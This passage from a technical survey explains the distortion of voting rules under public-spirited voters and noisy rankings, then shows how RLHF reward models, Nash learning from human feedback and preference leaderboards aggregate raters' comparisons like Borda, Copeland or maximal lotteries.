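when every voter's public spirit is at least γ. The bound needs neither a common scale nor a space, and allows some voters to care a million times more than others.

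For Plurality, s is at least 1/m, so the rule's distortion is at most 1 + m(1 − γ)/γ. For Copeland, at most two majority contests separate the winner from the best option, as in the spatial proof. In each contest s is at least 1/2, so Copeland's distortion is at most (1 + 2(1 − γ)/γ)². Both bounds are exact when all voters have the same γ.

| Public spirit (γ) | Copeland, any number of options | Plurality, 10 options | Plurality, 100 options |
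|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 361 | 91 | 901 |
| 0.25 | 49 | 31 | 301 |
| 0.5 | 9 | 11 | 101 |
| 0.8 | 2.25 | 3.5 | 26 |

Copeland's figure doesn't grow with the number of options, but it is lower than Plurality's only when there are more than 4/γ options. When voters have little public spirit and there are few options, Plurality therefore has the better guarantee.

The bounds weaken but still hold when some voters are selfish or voters misjudge utilities to a limited degree. If a quarter of voters have no public spirit and the rest have γ = 0.5, Copeland's bound rises from 9 to 25. If all voters have γ = 0.5 but may overestimate both their own utilities and the average by up to a factor of 2, it rises to 64. Voters need only a rough sense of these quantities, which matters because Flanigan and colleagues doubt that people could give useful numbers for them. No such bound covers voters who see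 no harm at all in something that ruins a minority.

Greater public spirit lowers the worst-case loss, but not necessarily the loss in a particular election. Suppose a has the most welfare and wins, and b has more welfare than c. If voters become more public-spirited and move b above c, some rules can then elect b, which lowers welfare. Flanigan and colleagues prove that with three or more options, every rule can lose welfare in this way unless one voter decides everything or the rule sometimes elects an option that everybody ranks below another.

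Flanigan and colleagues propose using deliberation, in citizens' assemblies for example, to increase public spirit. They cite studies in which it increased public-spiritedness and empathy for members of other social groups. These studies are evidence about the direction of the effect, but the table requires a value of γ, and Copeland's bound changes by a factor of 40 between γ = 0.1 and γ = 0.5. Flanigan and colleagues call for experiments on how public spirit changes during deliberation, and leave open what happens when a few participants vote strategically while the rest consider the common good. Strategic participants could overstate their own stakes in the discussion, just as they could on a ballot that asks for numbers.

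## Random electorates and noisy rankings, 2019 to 2026

Worst-case analysis lets an adversary choose the voters' utilities, including ones that no real group of voters has ever had. Researchers can limit the adversary instead of asking voters for more information. One way is to draw the utilities at random. Another is to let the adversary choose the utilities but assume that voters make mistakes when they rank the options, more often between options they value almost equally.

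### Utilities drawn at random

Suppose each voter's utility for each option is an independent draw from one probability distribution, such as the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. With four options and uniform draws, a voter's highest draw averages 0.8, and the others average 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. An option's expected welfare, given the rankings, is the sum over all voters of the average draw for the place each voter gave it. Boutilier and colleagues concluded that the rule with the highest expected welfare gives an option points for each place on a ballot in proportion to the average draw for that place. For uniform draws the averages are evenly spaced, so the best rule is Borda.

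On the seven earlier ballots for which Plurality, Borda and Copeland gave different results, the expected welfare is 4.2 for option c, 3.8 for b, 3.2 for a and 2.8 for d. Option a has the lowest distortion on those ballots, but its expected welfare is almost a quarter lower than c's.

The best rule is different for other distributions. If each utility is 1 with a probability of 1% and otherwise 0, a voter values her first choice at 1 about 4% of the time and her second choice 0.06% of the time. Almost all expected welfare comes from first choices, so the best rule is practically Plurality, which elects a. If the probability is 99% instead, the winner depends on how many voters rank each option last, and c wins because nobody ranks it last.

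*The Distortion of Binomial Voting Defies Expectation* proves that no rule can guarantee any fixed share, however small, of the best expected welfare under every distribution on the scale from 0 to 1. This is a problem for an organiser who doesn't know the distribution. A rule that is optimal for one distribution may also do very badly under an almost identical one, although Borda performs well when the distribution is close to uniform.

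With only two options, majority rule gives the highest expected welfare under every distribution, provided the draws are independent. It also gives the highest expected ratio of the winner's welfare to the best option's. In the worst case on the unit-sum scale, however, the best option can have three times the winner's welfare.

For more options, the same paper proposes binomial voting. A voter's k-th choice gets points proportional to the probability that at least k of m fair coins land heads, where m is the number of options. With four options, the points are 15, 11, 5 and 1. Each coin stands for one draw, which has an even chance of being above the distribution's median, so the points measure how likely the k-th choice is to be worth more than the median. On the seven ballots, c wins with 73 points to 63 for b, 49 for a and 39 for d.

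If utilities lie between 0 and 1 and their median is ν, binomial voting achieves at least ν/2 times the expected welfare of the best rule. The winner has at least the average number of points, so in expectation at least half the voters value it at ν or more. Its expected welfare is therefore at least ν/2 per voter, and no option can be worth more than 1 per voter.

This guarantee is weak, because choosing an option at random also meets it. The expected utility of a randomly chosen option is the mean of the distribution, which is at least ν/2 because at least half of all draws are ν or more. For distributions that are symmetric around 1/2, the paper proves a guarantee of 1/3 for a rule that gives an option one point for each ballot that ranks it in the top half, which is less than the 1/2 guaranteed by choosing at random. The paper also shows that no rule designed without knowledge of the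 distribution can guarantee more than about 0.58 in this case. Binomial voting may still be a sensible rule, since it is the best one when every utility is 0 or 1 with equal probability, but the general guarantee gives little reason to prefer it to Borda.

### When strong preferences are rare

When utilities are independent draws from one distribution, options also differ in welfare only by luck. With 1,000 voters, ten options and uniform utilities, every option has a welfare of about 500, and the best has about 514 on average. A rule that ignores the ballots therefore loses less than 3% on average. Caragiannis and Fehrs measure average distortion as the expected welfare of the best option divided by that of the winner. They note that under uniform utilities this ratio is never more than 2 for a rule that ignores the ballots, even with very few voters.

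But they also give a distribution for which every rule, including every lottery, has an average distortion of order m. Each utility is 1 with a probability of 1/(nm), where n is the number of voters, and otherwise 0. On average, then, only one of the electorate's nm utilities is 1. At least one is 1 with a probability of at least 63%, so the best option has an expected welfare of at least 0.63. But a voter who cares about an option submits one ranking among thousands of random ones, and nothing on her ballot sets it apart. If there are at least 6m ln m voters, the winner's expected welfare is at most 4/m. With 100 options and 2,764 voters, every rule therefore loses a factor of at least 15.8, while picking an option at random loses at most a factor of 100.

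So average-case analysis does not necessarily give lower figures than worst-case analysis. Losses remain large if strong preferences are rare, since rankings don't show who has them. Asking each voter the value of her first choice fixes this example, because her answer reveals whether she cares. Caragiannis and Fehrs prove that one value question per voter keeps average distortion below a constant whenever all utilities are 0 or 1, whatever the probability of a 1. For other distributions, they use one question per voter and a lottery, with a loss that grows with the logarithm of m and with the logarithm of the variance divided by the squared mean.

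The main weakness of all these results is the assumption that utilities are independent. *The Distortion of Binomial Voting Defies Expectation* acknowledges that some options are stronger than others and that a voter's utilities are related. An American voter whose favourite candidate is a Republican will probably prefer another Republican to a Democrat. The assumption also fails when a group votes on drafts of a text and some are plainly better written than others.

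### Rankings that contain mistakes

The second approach assumes nothing about how utilities are distributed. The adversary can choose any utilities between 0 and 1, including ones that make some options better than others or that are related across voters. The only randomness is in how voters turn their utilities into rankings.

In the Bradley-Terry model, a voter with utilities u(x) and u(y) ranks x above y with probability

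1 / (1 + e^(−β(u(x) − u(y))))

The number β sets how closely rankings follow utilities. Voters rank at random when β = 0, and their chance of making a mistake approaches zero as β grows.

| Utility gap | 0 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better option ranked higher, β = 1 | 50% | 50.2% | 52.5% | 62.2% | 73.1% |
| Better option ranked higher, β = 5 | 50% | 51.2% | 62.2% | 92.4% | 99.3% |
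| Better option ranked higher, β = 20 | 50% | 55.0% | 88.1% | 99.995% | almost 100% |

The Plackett-Luce model extends this to full rankings. Each option has a weight of e^(βu), where u is the voter's utility for it. She draws her first choice with probability proportional to these weights, then her second choice from the remaining options in the same way, and so on. Suppose β is 5 and a voter values three options at 1, 0.5 and 0. The weights are 148.4, 12.2 and 1, so she ranks the best option first about 92% of the time and gets the whole order right about 85% of the time. For any two options, the probability that she ranks one above the other is the same as in the Bradley-Terry model. Equivalently, she adds a random error to each utility and ranks the options by the results.

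Mistakes in ranking reduce the loss because they are more likely when a voter cares less. In the original two-option example, the adversary creates a tie by having the indifferent half of the voters rank a first. In the Bradley-Terry model, those voters split evenly, so their votes cancel out. With 1,000 voters and β = 5, about 250 of the 500 indifferent voters rank b first, as do about 497 of b's 500 supporters. Option b therefore wins by roughly 747 to 253.

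If the probability of ranking x above y rose linearly with the utility gap, each voter's expected contribution to x's lead over y would be proportional to how much more utility she gets from x than from y, so in a large electorate the option with more welfare would win every pairwise vote. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, compare this linear case with Caragiannis and Procaccia's rovers, which vote in proportion to utility. In the Bradley-Terry model, however, the probability follows an S-shaped curve that rises steeply for small gaps and flattens for large ones, so voters with large gaps have too little influence relative to what they stand to gain or lose.

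### Two straight lines around the curve

Gölz and colleagues calculate how much welfare the flattening can lose by placing the curve between two straight lines. One line touches the curve where it is steepest, at a gap of zero, and at β = 5 its slope is 1.25 per unit of utility. The other joins the points on the curve at gaps of 0 and 1, and its slope is only 0.493, because the probability rises from 50% to 99.3%. The curve lies between these two lines for positive gaps within that range, and the same holds in mirror image for negative gaps.

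Take one voter's probability of ranking x above y, minus 1/2, as her contribution to x's lead. This contribution is always at most

1.25 × u(x) − 0.493 × u(y)

If she values x more, the steep line limits her contribution to at most 1.25 × (u(x) − u(y)), and subtracting 0.493 × u(y) instead of 1.25 × u(y) can't lower that limit. If she values y more, her contribution is negative and at most 0.493 × (u(x) − u(y)), and multiplying u(x) by 1.25 instead of 0.493 can't lower that limit. In both cases, her contribution is therefore at most 1.25 × u(x) − 0.493 × u(y).

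Averaging over all voters replaces u(x) and u(y) with the average utilities A(x) and A(y). If x wins or ties the vote against y, its average lead is at least zero, so

0 ≤ 1.25 × A(x) − 0.493 × A(y)

and y has at most 1.25/0.493, or about 2.53, times the welfare of x. For any β, the same steps give a limit of

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

which is close to β/2 unless β is small. This is a guarantee for majority rule with two options.

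With more options, there may be no option that beats or ties every other, but there is always a lottery over the options that does so on average, called a maximal lottery. It comes from a game in which two players each name an option, and the player whose option more voters prefer wins the difference in votes from the other. Because the game is the same for both players, each has a strategy that never loses on average, and this strategy is a maximal lottery.

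Suppose 55% of voters prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C and 65% prefer C to A. The maximal lottery picks A with probability 1/3, B with probability 1/2 and C with probability 1/6. Its expected vote share against A is 1/3 × 50% + 1/2 × 45% + 1/6 × 65% = 50%, counting A against itself as a tie. It also ties with B and C. If one option beats every other head-to-head, the maximal lottery always elects it.

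The guarantee for two options then carries over to any number of options. A maximal lottery gets at least half the votes on average against the best option, and averaging the inequality over the lottery's draws gives the same limit on distortion, about 2.53 at β = 5. But with error-free rankings and unit-sum utilities, maximal lotteries have unbounded distortion, for the same reason Copeland does. Gölz and colleagues prove that the limit under noisy rankings also holds when a language model must stay close to its starting point.

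### A small minority that cares a great deal

Gölz and colleagues also show that a large class of rules can't guarantee anything better. Their example has one special option, a, and many others that all voters consider equally good. With β = 5, it can look like this:

| | Share of voters | Utility for a | Utility for each other option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority | 19.9% | 1 | 0 |
| Majority | 80.1% | 0 | 0.1 |
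| Average over all voters | | 0.199 | 0.080 |

In a vote between *a* and any other option, the minority choose *a* 99.3% of the time and the majority choose the other option 62.2% of the time, which gives *a* exactly half the votes. The other options also tie with each other, since nobody prefers one to another. Because every contest is a tie, pairwise results don't distinguish *a* from the other options. With *m* options, the rule must elect at least one of them with probability at most 1/*m*, and the adversary can make that option *a*. When *m* is large, the rule almost always elects one of the others, and the group loses a factor of about 2.48 in welfare.

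If the majority's utility is 0.01 instead of 0.1, a minority of 2.5% is enough to produce the ties, and the factor rises to about 2.53, which is almost the limit for maximal lotteries. The loss comes from the flat part of the curve. A voter with a gap of 1 has only about four times the influence of a voter with a gap of 0.1, although she has ten times as much at stake.

This lower bound applies to every rule if each voter compares only one pair of options. If voters compare more pairs, it applies to rules that give a probability of at most 1/m to an option that loses all its pairwise contests. Maximal lotteries, Borda and Copeland all meet this condition.

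Full rankings contain more information than this argument uses. With the utilities in the table and 100 options, a minority voter ranks a first about 60% of the time. Option a gets about 12% of all first places and every other option gets less than 1%, so plurality would elect a, the best option. Alipour and Goyal point out that the limit isn't universal, and leave open how low the distortion of a deterministic rule can be.

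### Borda and Copeland against Plurality

Gölz and colleagues proved in 2025 that Borda's distortion under noisy comparisons grows at most with the square of β. In February 2026, Alipour and Goyal lowered Borda's bound to twice the limit for maximal lotteries and proved the same bound for Copeland. At β = 5, the bound is 5.07 for any number of options.

In the proof for Copeland, the limit of 2.53 applies if the winner w beats or ties the best option b directly. Otherwise, w beats or ties some option y that in turn beats or ties b. Applying the limit twice would multiply it by itself and give 6.42. Alipour and Goyal get a lower figure by comparing w and b with an imaginary option worth nothing to anyone. At β = 5 and in votes against y:

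1. The imaginary option gets a vote share at most 1.25 × A(w) below that of w, which has at least half the votes.
2. Its share is at least 0.493 × (A(b) − A(y)) below that of b, which has at most half.
3. So 0.493 × (A(b) − A(y)) is at most 1.25 × A(w), which means that b's average utility exceeds y's by at most 2.53 × A(w).

Since w beats or ties y, the average utility of y is also at most 2.53 × A(w). Adding the two bounds shows that the best option's average utility is at most 5.07 × A(w). The proof for Borda is similar but uses averages over all the winner's rivals instead of the single option y.

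The following table gives the known bounds in the limit of many voters. The last column is for β = 5 and 100 options.

| Rule | Distortion under noisy rankings | β = 5, 100 options |
|---|---|---|
| Maximal lotteries | at most about β/2 | at most 2.53 |
| Borda and Copeland | at most about β | at most 5.07 |
| Plurality | at least about half of e^β or of m, whichever is smaller, minus 1 | between 49 and 2,251 |
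| Plurality Veto, with or without pruning | at least (β ln m)/6 for certain β and m | no bound proved |
| A random voter's first choice | at least almost m for very large β, at most m × e^β | at least 19.6 |

Plurality fails because of vote splitting. Suppose 2% of voters value only option w, while the other 98% value the remaining 99 options at 1 each and w at 0. At β = 5, w's supporters rank it first about 60% of the time, which gives it 1.2% of first places. The other options split the rest, about 1% each. Plurality elects w, although every other option has 49 times its welfare. Borda and Copeland would elect one of the others.

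This reverses the ranking of these rules under error-free rankings and unit-sum utilities. With noise, an option that beats others by a clear margin must be worth something to at least one voter, so Borda and Copeland no longer do as badly. Plurality also does worse because of the change of scale, since the majority can now assign the maximum utility to each of 99 options instead of dividing one point among them.

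Plurality Veto also does worse. In Alipour and Goyal's example, half the voters are almost indifferent but slightly prefer every other option to b, the best one. The other half value b at 1/2 and a few other options at 1, which differ from voter to voter. At β = 10 and with 400 options, b gets about 0.15% of first places and at least 0.6% of last places. The almost indifferent voters therefore remove all of b's tokens, and the winner has about a tenth of b's welfare.

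However, the evidence against Plurality Veto is weaker than the table suggests. Its lower bound exceeds the upper bound for Borda and Copeland only when (ln m)/6 > 1, which requires more than 400 options. With 10,000 options, the lower bound is about 1.5 times the upper bound. The theorem also doesn't apply at β = 5, whatever the number of options. These results therefore don't show that Plurality Veto is worse than Copeland in an election with ten candidates.

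A lottery still has an advantage over deterministic rules that use only pairwise votes. Suppose three options beat each other in a cycle, each by 51% to 49%. A deterministic rule must pick one, and some utilities consistent with these votes make its pick the worst of the three. Alipour and Goyal prove that every deterministic rule based on pairwise margins rounded to a fixed precision can lose a factor of almost (5/8)β when β is large, compared with about β/2 for maximal lotteries. For Borda and Copeland, the worst case approaches β. At β = 5, Borda's distortion lies between 3.48 and 5.07 if there are enough options; the lower bound comes from a formula by Gölz and colleagues.

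Alipour and Goyal also cite work by Goyal and Sahasrajit Sarmasarkar on noisy rankings in the spatial model. In that model, too, noise improves the guarantee for Copeland and worsens it for Plurality Veto, whose metric distortion can then grow with the number of options.

### How much mistakes can reveal

These guarantees depend on β. Gölz and colleagues suggest expressing β as an error rate, the probability that a voter ranks an option worth 0 above one worth 1. They assume a rate of 1%, which corresponds to a β of about 4.6 and a limit of 2.34 for maximal lotteries. The 1% is an illustration and doesn't come from data. Other rates give the following limits.

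| Error rate for the largest possible gap | β | Maximal lotteries, at most | Borda and Copeland, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 | 1.37 | 2.75 |
| 5% | 2.9 | 1.64 | 3.27 |
| 1% | 4.6 | 2.34 | 4.69 |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 3.46 | 6.92 |
| 0.01% | 9.2 | 4.61 | 9.21 |

The limits no longer depend on the number of options, but they rise as voters rank more accurately, the opposite of what one would want from a measure of how well a vote works. Voters who never make mistakes reveal nothing about how strong their preferences are, and the limit then goes to infinity. The limits change slowly with the error rate, so a rough estimate of β would be enough.

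The limits in the table assume an unlimited number of voters. With fewer voters, random errors can elect the worse option. Suppose 1% of voters value only b and everyone else is indifferent between a and b. At β = 5, b can expect 50.5% of the votes. With 1,000 voters, chance shifts this share by about 1.6 percentage points in a typical election, so a wins almost 38% of the time even though nobody values it. With 100,000 voters, a wins only about once in a thousand elections. Gölz and colleagues show that the error from a limited sample shrinks roughly as the inverse square root of the number of voters, so a small committee can't rely on these guarantees.

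The model also has voters respond to the difference between two utilities, while distortion measures their ratio. If everyone values a at 0.01 and b at 0.02, then b is twice as good by the ratio, yet a still gets almost 49% of the votes at β = 5. Alipour and Goyal consider this a limitation of the framework. In the passionate-minority example with a majority utility of 0.01, the loss of 2.53 corresponds to a difference of only 0.015 per voter on a scale from 0 to 1. Some of the worst ratios therefore occur when little is at stake for the group as a whole, although the minority in that example loses everything it cares about.

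A more serious problem is that people who don't care may not split evenly. They may choose the first option on the list, the longer of two texts or whatever their party recommends. Suppose 10% of voters value only b, while the other 90% see no value in either option but choose a 56% of the time out of habit. Option a then wins with about 50.4% of the votes although nobody values it, so the distortion is infinite. A lean of six percentage points among indifferent voters is enough to break the guarantee, and adding voters doesn't help because the lean doesn't average out.

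The model also assumes that all voters are equally careful. The probability of a mistake depends only on β multiplied by the utility gap, so a voter with a β of 5 and a gap of 0.2 chooses the better option 73% of the time, as does one with a β of 1 and a gap of 1. Suppose 60% of voters are in a hurry, with a β of 1, and value only a, while the other 40% have a β of 5 and value only b. Option a has 1.5 times as much welfare, but it gets only 44% of the votes because the hurried voters make more mistakes.

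The noise model also depends on comparing utilities between people. It uses the consistency of a person's choices as a sign of how much she cares, with the same conversion for everyone, instead of requiring each voter's utilities to add up to 1. Someone who shares Arrow's doubts about adding up utilities has no more reason to accept this scale than the unit-sum one.

Evidence from real raters would have to separate these possibilities. If two people disagree about which option is better, one of them may have made a mistake, or they may want different things. Asking the same person the same question several times shows how consistent she is, provided she doesn't just remember her earlier answer, but it doesn't show whether an inconsistent rater is careless or indifferent. To find out, researchers would need to measure separately what each rater has at stake and check that people with little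 at stake favor neither option.

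## Training a reward model on raters' comparisons, 2023 to 2026

Developers of language models collect judgements from many raters, and the usual training method treats disagreement among them as error. This method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has three steps:

1. Raters see a prompt and two responses, and choose the better response.
2. The developer fits a reward model, which gives each response a single score, to all the comparisons together.
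3. The developer trains the language model to produce responses with high scores while staying close to its starting point.

The second step uses the Bradley-Terry model, but with one shared score r in place of each rater's own utilities. The predicted vote between two responses therefore depends only on the gap between their scores. The developer picks the scores that make the observed choices as likely as possible. Gölz and colleagues call the result the utility function of a "mythical" user. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, note that the method has worked well on tasks where raters largely agree. When raters want different things, fitting the scores amounts to holding a Borda vote among them.

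### Why the fitted rewards follow Borda

The proof assumes that there are many comparisons, that the reward model can give each response any score, and that both responses in a comparison come independently from the same pool.

At the best fit, a small change in any one score brings no improvement. Raising r(x) slightly improves the fit if x wins more often than the scores predict, and worsens it if x wins less often. So for every response x, the actual and predicted win rates must be equal on average over the rivals y in the pool:

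average share of raters who prefer x to y = average of 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(x) − r(y))))

The left side is x's Borda score, expressed as an average vote share. The right side averages the Bradley-Terry predictions and is the same increasing function of r(x) for every response. A response with a higher Borda score therefore has a higher reward.

Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 paper on tournaments. Anand Siththaranjan and colleagues applied the result to RLHF in 2023.

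Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, give an example with five people and three colours. Two people rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green. Red wins 7 pairwise votes, blue 6 and green 2, so the reward model scores red highest, although three of the five people put blue first. The best-fitting scores are about 1.55 for red, 1.24 for blue and 0 for green. These scores imply that 58% of people prefer red to blue, but only 40% do. No scores can match all three vote shares, and the best fit is somewhat inaccurate on each.

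Many developers don't train on the split votes. They replace the raters' judgements on each pair with the majority's choice, so a vote of three to two becomes a plain win. The average vote share of a response then becomes the share of majority contests it wins, and the same proof shows that the rewards follow Copeland. In the colour example, blue beats both rivals and gets the highest score. (Its score would grow without limit because it never loses, but a small penalty on large scores keeps it finite without changing the order.)

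The change from Borda to Copeland can therefore come from a step that looks like routine data cleaning. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) describes attempts to choose the voting rule deliberately by designing training losses that imitate particular rules. The number of raters per pair also matters. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) credits Xiao and colleagues with showing that RLHF follows pairwise majorities if a single rater labels each pair. But the label then depends on who that rater is, and in the colour example two of the five people would choose red over blue.

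Borda and Copeland have the same known guarantee under noisy comparisons. Alipour and Goyal proved a bound of twice the limit for maximal lotteries, so at β = 5 the best response has at most 5.07 times the winner's welfare. An earlier proof by Gölz and colleagues covers only Borda and gives 6.42, the square of the maximal lotteries limit. Either figure applies to RLHF only if the language model is free to produce the highest-scoring response every time.

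### What staying close to the starting model does

In practice the third step limits how far the model can move. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For each response, it takes the logarithm of the trained model's probability divided by the starting model's, and averages these logarithms over the responses that the trained model produces. Training maximises the average reward minus λ times this divergence, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The best solution gives each response a probability proportional to

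(starting probability) × e^(r / λ)

Suppose the starting model outputs the three colours equally often. With λ = 1, the trained model outputs red 51% of the time, blue 38% and green 11%. With λ = 0.1, a weaker penalty, it outputs red more than 95% of the time, even though red's lead over blue in the reward is small and most raters would rank blue above red.

The original model also affects the result. If it says blue 99% of the time and red 1%, the trained model with λ = 0.1 still says red less than 20% of the time. The penalty can keep a model from reaching the response with the highest reward, and the outcome then depends on how the reward model ranks the responses the model can reach.

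### Three answers and an exponential loss

Gölz and colleagues show that this order can be badly wrong, using an example with three answers, a, b and c. The numbers below are for β = 5.

| | Share of raters | Utility of a | Utility of b | Utility of c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority | 3% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Majority | 97% | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | | 0.194 | 0.030 | 0.970 |

Answer c is by far the best. Suppose the pool of responses contains 198 wordings of c that everyone considers equally good, and one wording each of a and b. Almost all comparisons that involve a or b are against c. Because the minority strongly prefers b to c, b wins 3.6% of the time and a wins 3.2%. The reward model therefore scores b above a.

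If raters compare a and b directly, a wins 71% of the time. But this is only one of each answer's 199 comparisons, so it hardly affects either answer's score.

If the language model could produce c, the order of a and b wouldn't matter. The example therefore uses a starting model that produces a and b about half the time each, and c so rarely that the limit on KL divergence practically rules it out after training. The limit still allows probability to shift freely between a and b. RLHF moves nearly all of it to b, although a has about 6.5 times as much welfare.

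The loss grows rapidly with β. The table covers the case where the minority is just large enough to put b ahead and raters almost never compare a with b.

| β | Minority needed | Loss under RLHF | Limit for Nash learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.2% | 8.7 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 0.016% | 641 | 5.0 |
| 15 | 0.0001% | about 63,000 | 7.5 |

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) is a popular method that trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. It has the same welfare losses in this analysis because it optimises an equivalent objective.

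The larger figures require raters who almost never make mistakes. At β = 10, a rater misjudges the largest possible gap in utility only once in about 22,000 comparisons. The example also requires a pool of compared responses very different from what the starting model produces. A developer can avoid this mismatch by drawing the responses from the starting model. Gölz and colleagues do not determine how much RLHF can lose in that case. They know only that the loss can still approach β when β is large. Halpern and colleagues cite another paper whose title describes RLHF as "a decent utilitarian aligner".

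### How Nash learning avoids this loss

Nash learning from human feedback trains a language model through a game between two models instead of giving each answer a single score. Both models must stay within the permitted distance of the starting model. They answer the same prompt, and each model's payoff is the share of raters who prefer its answer. The goal is a model that no permitted opponent beats on average. With no limit on distance, such a model is a maximal lottery.

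In the example, the two players can choose only between a and b. Since a wins 71% of direct comparisons, the trained model produces a.

The argument for maximal lotteries also proves the general guarantee. The permitted opponents include the model with the highest welfare within the allowed distance, and the Nash model gets at least half the votes against it, so the limit of 2.53 at β = 5 still holds. The proof doesn't depend on the starting model or on how far training may move from it. It also covers training with a KL penalty instead of a fixed limit on distance, if one compares the result with models that have moved no further from the starting model.

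Nash learning still has to estimate the vote shares. With 200 responses in the pool, only one random comparison in 19,900 is between a and b. A data set of 100,000 comparisons would contain about five of these, and b would win a majority of them about 15% of the time. Gölz and colleagues' bound for limited data gets worse as the rarest response in the pool becomes rarer. For open-ended text, most possible pairs never come up, so developers have to predict the missing vote shares with another trained model, whose errors the theorem doesn't cover.

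### Which pairs raters compare, and public leaderboards

The proof of the Borda result assumes that the two responses in each comparison are drawn independently from the same pool. If some pairs appear more often than such draws would produce, even the order of the rewards can depend on the choice of pairs.

The choice of which pairs raters compare can determine which option scores highest, even if their preferences stay the same. In the earlier voting cycle, 55% prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C and 65% prefer C to A. If nearly all comparisons are of A with B and B with C, the best-fitting scores put A first. If most are of B with C and C with A, B comes first, and if most are of C with A and A with B, C comes first.

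Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion of RLHF has no upper limit when the developer can choose pairs in this way, whatever the value of β. Nash learning keeps its guarantee as long as every pair comes up often enough to estimate.

The same problem affects public leaderboards of language models. On Chatbot Arena, users submit a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and pick the one they prefer. The leaderboard fits Bradley-Terry scores to these choices and ranks the models by score. The models are the options, and each combination of a user and a prompt is a voter. If the two models in each contest are drawn independently from a fixed pool, the ranking follows Borda. The bound for Borda then limits how much more utility the average user could get from another model than from the leader. Average utility could be lost if a model that most users find slightly better ranks above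 one that a minority needs for demanding work.

Gölz and colleagues (2025) note that Chatbot Arena showed new and highly ranked models more often than others, so its pairs did not meet the condition for this bound. They suggest that maximal lotteries or Copeland might give more reliable rankings, but leave this for future work. They show that a leaderboard can be wrong by a large factor, but don't estimate the error of any actual ranking.

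### Near-duplicate responses

When raters' comparisons are noisy, the limits on the welfare loss no longer depend on the number of options. That number still affects the learned reward, because a language model can express one answer in many ways.

In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove this with three types of raters, who make up 40%, 30% and 30% of the population. Each type's choices follow a Bradley-Terry model with its own scores for three responses, a, b and c. Overall, 64% of raters prefer a to b, 64% prefer b to c and 55% prefer c to a. The table gives each response's average vote share against its rivals, before and after adding a second copy of c.

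| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy of c | 54.5% | 50.0% | 45.5% |
| Two copies of c | 51.4% | 54.6% | 47.0% |

Adding a copy of c, the lowest-scoring response, moves b from second place to first, because b does well against c and this result now counts twice. Response a has the highest average on the raters' own scores, so the copy also lowers their welfare, though only by about 9%.

The loss can be much larger. In the example with 198 wordings of c, the reward model scores b above a because c appears so often. If the pool held one wording of each answer and raters compared all pairs equally often, a would score higher than b.

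Developers could delete exact copies, but Halpern and colleagues point out that paraphrases, reordered explanations and longer or shorter versions of the same answer are harder cases. The number of these in a data set depends largely on how developers sampled and filtered the responses.

*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* proposes weighting each response by how much of the space of possible responses lies closer to it than to any other response in the pool. Two nearly identical responses then share roughly the weight that one of them would have had alone. This prevents near-duplicates from shifting the learned reward if raters' preferences change smoothly from one response to a similar one, but someone still has to define similarity. A measure based on wording could treat "take the medicine" and "don't take the medicine" as near-duplicates.

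Maximal lotteries are immune to exact copies. A near-copy can change them, however, even when the difference between the two responses is tiny.

### Reward models that must generalise

So far, each response could have any score. A real reward model has to score responses that no rater has seen, so it computes scores from features of the text. A change that improves the fit for one pair also affects the scores of all other responses that share those features.

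In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024), Ge and colleagues studied the simplest case, in which the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features. They proved that the fitted model can rank one response above another even if every rater has the opposite preference, which the Borda count never does.

A small case with two features shows how it can happen.

| Response | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Rank for 60% of raters | Rank for 40% of raters |
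|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| b | −100 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| c | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| d | 0 | 0 | 4 | 2 |

Every rater ranks c above d. The two differ only in feature 1, so the reward model ranks them correctly only if it gives that feature a positive weight. But the best fit gives feature 2 a weight of about 0.25 and feature 1 a weight of about −0.0004, so it ranks d above c.

The other comparisons cause this. Responses a and b each beat d by 60% to 40%, so their scores should exceed d's by similar amounts, but a has twice as much of feature 2 as b. The fit reduces the difference by giving feature 1 a slightly negative weight, which raises b's score because b has −100 of that feature. The unanimous vote for c over d pushes the weight up, but only weakly, because c and d differ by just 1 on feature 1.

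The numbers are contrived, and the error here is tiny. Ge and colleagues show that the problem affects a broad family of training losses, including the standard one. Halpern and colleagues report that Hollender and Kraiczy extended the result to more flexible reward models. Larger models may make such errors less often, but these theorems don't establish how often the errors occur in practice.

The worst-case loss can be smaller if raters' own utilities are also weighted sums of known features. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (2025) studies this case. Responses with identical features must then have the same utility, so adding duplicates does not change the worst-case loss.

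Linear utilities also make it easier to learn how opinions vary among raters. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that, under mild conditions, two comparisons per rater are enough to identify which types of rater exist and how common each is. One isn't enough because an even split among raters could mean that nobody has a preference or that two equal groups disagree strongly. Data sets that record only one choice per person, or don't record who made which choice, therefore lose information that would have been easy to keep.

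### Training as a choice among impacts

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, use linear utilities to describe training by its effects on people. They consider a model that repeatedly chooses between two responses. For each choice, they subtract the second response's features from the first's and multiply the result by *p* − 1/2, where *p* is the model's probability of choosing the first. The model's impact is the average of these products over all choices, a list with one number per feature.

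A person's welfare is then the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by the weight she gives that feature. A score of zero means she does as well as she would if the model tossed a coin each time. Since everybody's welfare is a weighted sum of the same short list of numbers, finding the model with the highest total welfare is a linear optimisation problem.

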